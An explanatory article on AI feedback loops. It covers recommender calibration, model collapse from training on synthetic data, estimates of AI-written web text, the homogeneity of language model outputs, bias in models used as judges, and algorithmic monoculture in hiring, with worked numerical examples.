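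Calibration, a form of diversity-aware ranking, keeps the mix of recommendations close to the mix in a person's history. If 30 per cent of the articles a woman reads come from the right and 70 per cent from the left, her list keeps roughly that split instead of drifting towards the left. In a simulation with 40,000 news articles, *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) found that calibration slowed polarisation but did not stop it. Earlier recommendations have already shaped the woman's history, so if they narrowed her reading, calibration will preserve the narrower mix.

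A platform that wanted to go further would have to decide which differences matter, such as political slant, genre or publisher size, and how much engagement to give up for more variety. More variety may also not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The participants watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that opposing views can provoke a backlash, in which case a feed that shields people from such views might leave them less polarised.

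## Generative models trained on the output of earlier models

A recommender's output affects its training data only after someone acts on it, but developers can train directly on a generative model's text and images. Researchers call this material synthetic data. Some developers produce it deliberately, for instance when medical records are too private to share, while others collect it by accident along with other material from the web.

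If each model learns mainly from the previous model's output, the models can lose rare cases and then get worse overall. This is known as model collapse.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a large body of text. A random sample of 1,000 words will contain it once on average, but the chance that it is missing is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. If the word is missing, a simple model that estimates frequencies by counting would give it a probability of zero. The model's text would never contain the word, so a second model fitted only to that text could not produce it either.

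A word that appears in one sample can still be missing from the next. Suppose ten models are trained in sequence, the first on 1,000 words of the original text and each later one on 1,000 words written by the model before it. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text has about an 84 per cent chance of disappearing by the end. A word that makes up one in 100 is much less likely to disappear, and its chance of being missing from the first sample is about one in 23,000.

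When each language model is trained only on its predecessor's output, the number of different words keeps falling. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the end point as a single remaining word. The chance that a given word is the one that survives equals its share of the original text. A rare word's average frequency over many repeated runs of this process stays the same, because it tends to become more common in the runs where it survives, which offsets the runs where it disappears.

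Unlike a model that only counts words, real language models give some probability to words that never appeared in a particular context in their training data. This can slow the loss, but those probabilities are partly guesses.

The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose the original data follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each new model takes 100 points from the previous model's curve and fits its own by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those points most probable. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because it uses distances from the sample's own mean, and the points lie closer to that than to the true mean. For n points the average shrinkage is (n − 1)/n, so with 100 points

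expected variance after t generations = 0.99^t × original variance.

After 100 generations, the expected variance of the fitted curve is about 37 per cent of the original. The mean also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last model's curve is therefore too narrow and in the wrong place.

A few runs that keep a wide curve pull up the average, while the median run ends with about 13 per cent of the original variance. Statisticians usually correct the shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This would keep the expected variance constant, but the median run would still fall to about 36 per cent. Larger samples help much more. With 10,000 points per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations would be 99 per cent of the original.

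### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that training indiscriminately on model output caused irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappeared. This happened in large language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

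Their analysis identifies three sources of error, which Xie and Hu list. Statistical approximation error comes from learning from a limited sample, as in the examples above. Functional expressivity error arises when the model's form cannot represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the combined heights of adults and toddlers will generate many heights that are rare in both groups. The next model is trained only on those generated heights, so it cannot recover the two original groups. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

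The settings used to generate text can add to these errors. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If it has learned that people choose one phrase 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, it will produce the second only 1.2 per cent of the time. A successor that learns those frequencies perfectly and uses the same setting will produce it about 0.015 per cent of the time.

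A developer who tracks only an average score could miss the early stages. According to Xie and Hu, the first signs include frequent words becoming more probable, fewer distinct phrases, and worse results on rare subjects.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In these examples, each new model learns only from its predecessor's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when the real data was kept and each new batch of synthetic data was added to it.

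A simpler version of the bell curve example shows why. Suppose its width is known and each model estimates only the mean. With 100 real points, the first estimate is typically off by 0.10 standard deviations. If each later model learns only from 100 points generated by the one before, the errors build up, and after 100 more rounds the typical error is about 1.0 standard deviations.

Now suppose we add each batch of 100 synthetic points to all the earlier data. When added, the first batch makes up half of the dataset, the second a third, and the hundredth about 1 per cent. Each new batch's random error therefore has less effect than the previous one's, and after 100 rounds the typical miss is only 0.13.

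By then the dataset contains 10,100 points. If they were all real, the typical error in the estimated mean would be 0.01. The synthetic points add no information about the true mean, and the original 100 points alone would have given a slightly better estimate. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that a model trained on accumulated data performs worse than one trained only on the real data.

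Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues were concerned with errors that grow without limit, and accumulating data prevents those. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would produce. The example with the accumulated dataset counts as collapse under that definition.

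### How much real data is enough

Later research has added conditions to the result on accumulation. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that stability depends on how accurate the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist even when developers mix real and synthetic data. These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding, because error can stay within limits while remaining higher than it would be with real data alone.

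Adding new real data in each round of training can make earlier errors fade. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture. In each round, a proportion α of the training data is new and real, and the rest comes from the current model. When the errors in each round are small, an error made m rounds earlier contributes to the current divergence in proportion to (1 − α)^(2m). The second column below applies this formula to an error made five rounds earlier, and the last column describes their simulation with artificial data.

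| Fresh real data in each round | Remaining weight of an error from five rounds ago | Result after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | The generated points had spread far from the original pattern |
| 50% | 0.1% | Some spreading, but the pattern was still visible |
| 90% | Almost zero | Stable |

With too little real data, the generated points in this simulation became more spread out, while the bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood became narrower. Collapse therefore doesn't always reduce variety. The theory also assumes that fresh data come from the same distribution as the original data, which may not be true of new human writing on the web if people's style is changing as they use AI.

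Developers also train on text from other companies' models. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Natural data are a stable source, and so is a model that nobody updates. A model that learns only from its own output is unstable, and in their theory any model that learns from it will collapse too, even if it also learns from a stable source. The number of training rounds does not matter as long as every model is connected to a stable source, directly or through other models. They prove this for linear regression and a broader class of statistical estimators, assuming that all the models are meant to learn about the same population.

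Synthetic data can also cause damage before anyone fits the final model. Scientists with many measurements often begin by discarding those that seem irrelevant, and a later model cannot use what they discarded. Zhang and Chen tested this step on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, replacing the real outcomes with labels produced by a chain of models. The selected genes increasingly differed from those selected using the real outcomes. Keeping all the earlier data prevents the loss of relevant measurements only if they still rank above the others in the combined data. If the ranking has reversed, more data of the same kind will not repair it.

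### When a model exaggerates the majority

Model collapse removes rare cases, and retraining can also strengthen an existing bias. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of an image-tagging model that labels female doctors as nurses. Its tags appear on the web, and the developer collects them as training data when updating the model.

Suppose people caption ambiguous pictures of hospital staff "nurse" 70 per cent of the time and "doctor" 30 per cent. A model that always gives the likelier caption will produce "nurse" every time. If its captions make up half of the next training set, the share of "nurse" rises to 85 per cent. A model that samples captions at random, in the proportions it learned, would leave the share at 70 per cent.

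Taori and Hashimoto show that the loop is more stable when the model has low calibration error, meaning that its outputs closely match the frequencies in its data, and when people label more of each new training set. Suppose the model uses "nurse" five percentage points more often than its latest training data did. If people write half of the captions in each new training set, the share of "nurse" in the data will settle at 75 per cent. If they write only a fifth, it will settle at 90 per cent, because each retrained model adds to the increase from earlier models.

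In experiments that trained models on the output of earlier models, gender bias grew significantly in a model that labelled what people in pictures were doing, and text generators became more toxic and repetitive. Generators that chose words at random according to their probabilities were much more stable than those using beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words. Preference training, which can make a language model's answers less varied, may also make its output match the frequencies in its training data less closely.

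Matching those frequencies does not remove a bias. The well-calibrated tagger would still apply the tag "nurse" 70 per cent of the time if most of the people in the pictures were doctors. Exaggerating the majority can sometimes be useful. If 70 per cent of web pages give the right answer to a factual question, a model that always gives the most common answer will be more accurate than the web.

### Checking synthetic data before using it

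Developers can select which of a model's outputs to train on, and the selected data can be better than the model's typical output. The simplest theories of model collapse assume instead that developers train on everything a model produces.

Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 mathematics problems. A successor given all of its answers would train on 40 wrong answers. A checker that rejects 90 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones would leave 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 93 per cent of the remaining data would be correct. The checker adds information that the model did not have, much as fresh real data would. Filtering works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in mathematics or programming.

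*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this kind of selection can prevent collapse. It also tests a method that generates practice problems aimed at a model's weaknesses, then keeps those on which the model is uncertain between several plausible answers. On four reasoning tests, the small model Qwen-3-4B averaged 71.1 per cent before training, 71.9 per cent after training on human data, and 72.9 per cent with the new method. Training on problems generated in a simpler way brought it to 71.5 per cent.

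These gains are small, and a stronger outside model checked and labelled the answers. The results therefore show that careful selection helps, but not that a model can keep improving using only its own output.

Luo and colleagues also found that training on unselected synthetic data can improve some skills and weaken others. One model got better at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, a difference that a single test score could hide.

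Checking answers for correctness does not guarantee variety, because they could all be right and use the same method. Filters can also miss subtler traits. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning, in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on those data also came to prefer owls, even after the data were filtered. This happened only when both models started from the same original model.

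Leading language models have kept improving while developers used synthetic data, and several practices may help explain why. Luo and colleagues note that synthetic data often come from a stronger model and are used in a single round of training, so there is no long chain of models in which errors can build up. Developers can also keep their old human text, reject bad answers, and order new examples in areas where a model is weak. Outsiders do not have the full training details for the leading models, so they cannot tell how much each practice contributes.

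### How much of the web contains AI text

Text that developers collect from the web may not have passed such checks. Three recent studies tried to measure how much of it AI has written or edited, with headline figures of 10, 24 and 35 per cent.

In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026 from Common Crawl, a large public web archive. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 per cent of the pages. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35 per cent.

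*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published material. The researchers took the earliest Internet Archive copy of each sampled page and examined its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, software classified about 35 per cent of newly published English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that 24 per cent of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

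| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Those in English only | 33% |

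Much of the difference comes from the age of the pages. If 300 of 1,000 pages date from after ChatGPT's release and 35 per cent of those contain AI text, that is 105 pages, or about 10 per cent of the total. This would reconcile the Pew Research Center's two figures, but only 10 to 15 per cent of its pages had a publication date, and Pew warns that those pages are not a random subset of the web.

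The share of all web pages that contain AI text is also growing faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They cite a study by the firm Graphite which found that the share of newly published articles that were mainly AI-generated was roughly stable, at nearly half, from early 2025 to early 2026. Both can be true because most web pages are older, so the overall share can keep rising as new pages are added.

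### What detectors miss and what they wrongly flag

All these figures depend on software that looks for patterns typical of AI writing. Suppose that 200 pages out of 1,000 contain AI text. A detector that catches 72 per cent of those 200 will flag 144. If it also wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of the other 800, that adds 36, for a total of 180. The measured share is then 18 per cent instead of 20. If none of the pages contained AI text, the same detector would still flag 45 of them.

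A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the raw figure:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, this gives (0.18 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045) = 0.20. Visokay and colleagues made a more elaborate correction of this kind, estimating false positives from pages collected before 2022, when very little web text came from AI, and detection rates from texts of known origin. Neither Pew nor Dolezal and colleagues corrected their figures for these errors.

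The correction does not fully explain why Pew found AI text on 10 per cent of English pages while Visokay and colleagues found it on 33 per cent of English-only pages. Both studies used the Open Pangram detector and sampled pages of any age from the same archive, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out short texts, and AI text was about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They may also have used a looser detector setting, since theirs flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1 per cent in Pew's sample.

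But correcting Pew's 10 per cent for a detection rate of 72 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent raises it only to about 13 per cent. If the two samples were otherwise alike, Pew's detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages for both figures to be right, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Visokay and colleagues put their overall estimate between 22.9 and 24.4 per cent, but this narrow range depends on their model's assumptions.

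They used a second detector on pages containing English, but in their fitted model it separated AI and human text little better than chance, so the estimates depend mainly on Open Pangram. Open Pangram detected only 36 per cent of AI texts in a set of languages other than English, and it wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of older pages that mixed English with another language. The corrected figures for these pages are therefore much less reliable than those for English.

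### Where AI text is less common

Government and university sites contain the least AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on about 6 per cent of .gov and .edu pages, 15 per cent of .org pages and 30 per cent of .com pages. Pew's uncorrected figures for English pages are lower but follow the same order, with about 1 per cent for .gov and .edu, 5 per cent for .org and 10 per cent for .com.

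AI text is also more common on sites that are less well linked. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the highest group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 per cent in the lowest, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest groups held about 70 per cent of the pages and accounted for 79 per cent of the growth since the end of 2021.

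These differences remained when Visokay and colleagues compared pages with a similar mix of language, length and type of site. AI text was also less common on pages with no English, at 17 per cent, though this comparison is weaker because the detector works less well in other languages.

Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9 per cent of the articles, mostly in small local papers. None of these figures covers social media posts, because Common Crawl cannot reach many of the major platforms and the detectors are unreliable on short texts.

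### Meaning, style and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web changed as AI text became more common. They scored how similar each page's meaning was to that of other pages collected in the same month, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. Pages with AI text averaged 0.070, which was 33 per cent higher than the 0.053 average for other pages. Both averages are low because most web pages are unrelated.

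In months with more AI text, pages were more similar to one another (a correlation of 0.47) and their language was more positive (0.56). But both results rest on fewer than 36 monthly samples from a period when AI text was rising steadily, so another change over the same period could have produced the correlations. AI pages may also be more alike because people use AI for certain kinds of page, such as product descriptions. The study did not compare human and AI texts on the same subject.

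Writing style did not become significantly more uniform. The correlation was 0.24, below the threshold of about 0.34 needed for significance with so few months of data. The measure was also crude, because it compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text, and two writers could use much the same sequences but sound very different.

Dolezal and colleagues had fifty people check factual claims from the pages and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the share of false claims. In a survey, 75 per cent of American adults said they were encountering more false information as AI content spread, and 83 per cent thought individual writing styles were disappearing. The web data confirm neither belief but are too limited to rule out a small change.

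Pew's word counts offer a check without a detector. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. These counts can show that the web's language has changed, but they cannot distinguish AI text from the writing of people who have picked up the same habits.

### How much reaches the training data

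Much of the text used to train leading language models comes from Common Crawl, so one model's output can enter a later model's training data. But developers filter the archive, remove duplicates and combine it with other sources, and the web studies measured pages before these steps. The share of AI text in a real training set could therefore be lower than the 24 per cent figure if a developer discards most pages from obscure sites, where AI text is common, or higher if the developer keeps them for their unusual subjects.

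Even knowing the share of AI text in a training set would not be enough to predict collapse. People usually choose which AI answers to publish and often edit them, which works as a rough filter. The text also comes from many models, and Dolezal and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such a mixture causes the damage seen when a model learns from its own output. They expect the web's AI text to matter mainly for the first stage of training, because later stages mostly use newly generated data or data from environments in which models practise tasks.

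Developers who want human text could filter out AI text with a detector, but they would also lose some human text. At the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found on older pages, filtering with Open Pangram would remove more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language. Keeping archives from before late 2022 avoids this problem, but those archives contain nothing about later events.

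The most direct test is to train similar models with and without AI text and compare them. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale and found that the AI text did not reduce accuracy. It also found that filtering out AI text can do harm if the filter removes more text than AI wrote. The AI text did not come from a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before, so the experiment could not test whether errors build up from one generation to the next.

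## Why language models give similar answers, and what follows when institutions share them

A language model's answers can be much less varied than the text it learned from, even if people wrote all of that text. When asked for a random weekday, the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong. When Gemma-3 names a city, it picks one of the same four 75 per cent of the time.

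This narrowing happens without a feedback loop, but it affects the loops that follow because people read and publish these answers and many institutions rely on the same few models.

### How a common answer becomes the usual one

Some ideas are already more common than others in the training data. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model trained on their work will give that metaphor a high probability. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, gives answers that vary roughly as much as its training text.

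Developers then train the model further, partly on example answers, which can add stock patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who studied why one open model often writes about lighthouses and a character called Elias. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used for this later training.

Preference training can narrow the answers again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favour familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters still tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. Under standard assumptions, the probabilities after preference training are

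π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here π_ref(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, π\*(y) is the probability after preference training, and r(y) is how good the answer really is. The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to one. α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text, and β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to the base model. If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all and cancels out, which leaves each answer's base-model probability raised to the power γ.

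Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so that γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If β were half as large, γ would be 3 and the probabilities would be about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but the amount of narrowing also depends on the developer's choice of β.

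Sampling settings can sharpen the result further. A temperature of 0.5 would square the probabilities again, to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable options that together reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the third joke would never appear, although the base model told it one time in five. (Real systems apply these settings to each word or word fragment rather than to whole jokes.)

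Raising the temperature cannot always restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls when they should have chosen evenly. On some questions, one option was over a million times as probable as the other (a gap of more than 14 on a natural-logarithm scale). At a temperature of 2, the ratio would still be about 1,100 to one.

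Researchers have not settled which stage of training reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity, while a common form of preference training reduced it. The lighthouse stories show that stock answers can also come from training examples.

### People and models on the same creativity tests

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) tested whether using several companies' models would restore variety. The study gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. The first test asks for unusual uses for an object such as a fork, the second for a chain of associations from a starting word, and the third for ten unrelated words.

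For the main comparison they kept seven models, one from each family, so that similarities within a family would not inflate the results. They used software that turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings get similar lists. The table shows the average distance between two responses, which is 0 if they have the same meaning and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

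| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' responses were about as original as people's when judged one at a time. The models scored slightly higher on two tests and people on the third. A user could therefore get a seemingly original answer without knowing that other users were getting much the same one.

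When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the average distance was still smaller between models (0.708) than between people (0.850), so the difference did not come only from models writing in a similar format. Five models from the Llama family were about as far apart as models from different companies.

Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised the distance on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576. But telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from changing the instructions, regardless of their content.

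Those models are now old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing models from different companies with similar release dates. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

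The decline appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models that Patel and colleagues tried. However, they did not control for answer length. Wenger and Kenett had found that the measured distance fell from 0.459 to 0.427 with a prompt that led to longer answers, so a change in length could explain some of the trend.

### How similar is too similar

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They scored how similar the answers were, with 1 for identical meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform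 Yourself."

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers would score if their ideas differed. Answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request will score higher whatever their ideas, because they share a subject and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this using Jiang and colleagues' data. Two answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8.

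Some of the effect remains after this correction. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people very commonly compare time to a river too.

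Neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people, but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submitted answers. Wenger and Kenett's study is therefore better evidence that models vary less than people do. Wenger and Kenett checked their participants' responses against ones that other researchers had collected in person around 2022 or earlier, and found a similar amount of variety.

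### Asking for several answers at once

Users can try to get more varied answers by changing only the prompt. In a method that Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The likeliest response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but the likeliest set of jokes with probabilities may be closer to the range that the base model learned. Similarly, models in survey simulations describe the spread of opinion better than they reproduce it when answering as individual respondents.

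In creative writing, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

Asking a model to state the probability of each answer may do little to widen the range of its answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this method, verbalized sampling, did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87 per cent when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 94 per cent of the answers rather than 92.

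Rewording a request for a single answer can also help, though it may vary the wording of the answers more than their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

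### Rewarding variety during training

Users should not have to know special prompts to get varied answers, so some researchers change the training instead. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DARLING. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity score, which is the share of the other seven answers that differ from it in meaning.

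Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two are the same pun on the word "bug". Each pun differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3, while the other jokes score 1. If a pun has a quality score of 0.9 and one of the other jokes has 0.7, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.7. DARLING therefore favours the other joke, whereas training on quality alone would favour the pun.

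Li and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows the number of distinct answers on a diversity benchmark and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
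| Before further training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training for quality alone cut the smaller model's distinct answers by about 60 per cent. Training with DARLING avoided this drop and raised quality more. In one example, a user asked where to shop for a leather wallet. The larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times, but after training with DARLING it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

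These results are good evidence that developers can improve quality without losing variety. DARLING makes one model's answers differ from each other, but two companies' models could still learn the same range of answers and make the same mistakes.

### When models judge other models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, as Li and colleagues did, because human raters are slow and expensive. If the judges prefer text like their own, training later models on their ratings would make those models write more like the judges.

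Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models recognise and favour their own text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which cites their work, shows that a similar favouritism can arise on factual questions, where style should not matter. A model judging answers without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

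Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 right, 55 of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If each question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will give the same wrong answer on about five of the 15. A judge that marks answers as right when they match its own will give the weaker model a score of about 55 + 5 = 60, which happens to be correct. If the two models give the same wrong answer on nine of the 15, the score rises to 64.

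Kim and colleagues found that 71 models answering questions of this type agreed at about that rate, 60 per cent on average. Models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Language models used as judges can also miss differences in human taste. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that language models' ratings matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. A judge that gives each answer a single score cannot represent this disagreement, so training on its scores may favour one group's taste.

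The same bias could affect hiring if a screening model favoured resumes that a similar model had helped write. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### Ten employers and one model

Monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if all the plants are alike.

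Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. If they all use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in five. In both cases, a good applicant gets two wrong rejections on average and each employer has the same error rate, so an audit of a single employer would not reveal the problem.

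*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. If two employers each have a 20 per cent error rate, the expected share is 4 per cent. If they use the same model, the actual share is 20 per cent, so the ratio is 5.

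Many employers use the same hiring tool because they buy it from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues note that about 700 companies were using HireVue in 2021. Different tools may also share parts, such as training data or a foundation model, which is a general model that developers adapt to many tasks.

Bommasani and colleagues used credit and census data to test the effect of sharing training data. They trained models for different prediction tasks either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. When the models shared records, their failures generally coincided more often, although their accuracy was almost the same. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for unequal treatment of groups could miss it.

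Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model failed on the same people less often than models trained only on those photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much larger training data may have kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity dataset. The failures were mistakes about earrings and necklaces, so the test shows how shared components can affect errors, but not how often employers reject the same person.

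### A more accurate tool and worse hires

Monoculture can also hurt the employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

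In an invented example, one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's evaluators rank the outstanding candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking her first 66 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 14 per cent.

| Choice of ranking | First firm's chance of hiring her | Second firm's chance | Chance that either does |
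|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 48% | 42% | 90% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43% | 43% | 86% |

("First" and "second" are only labels for the firms, since either may hire first.) Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it. If the algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate third, neither firm hires her, whereas two separate rankings would have given her a second chance of being hired.

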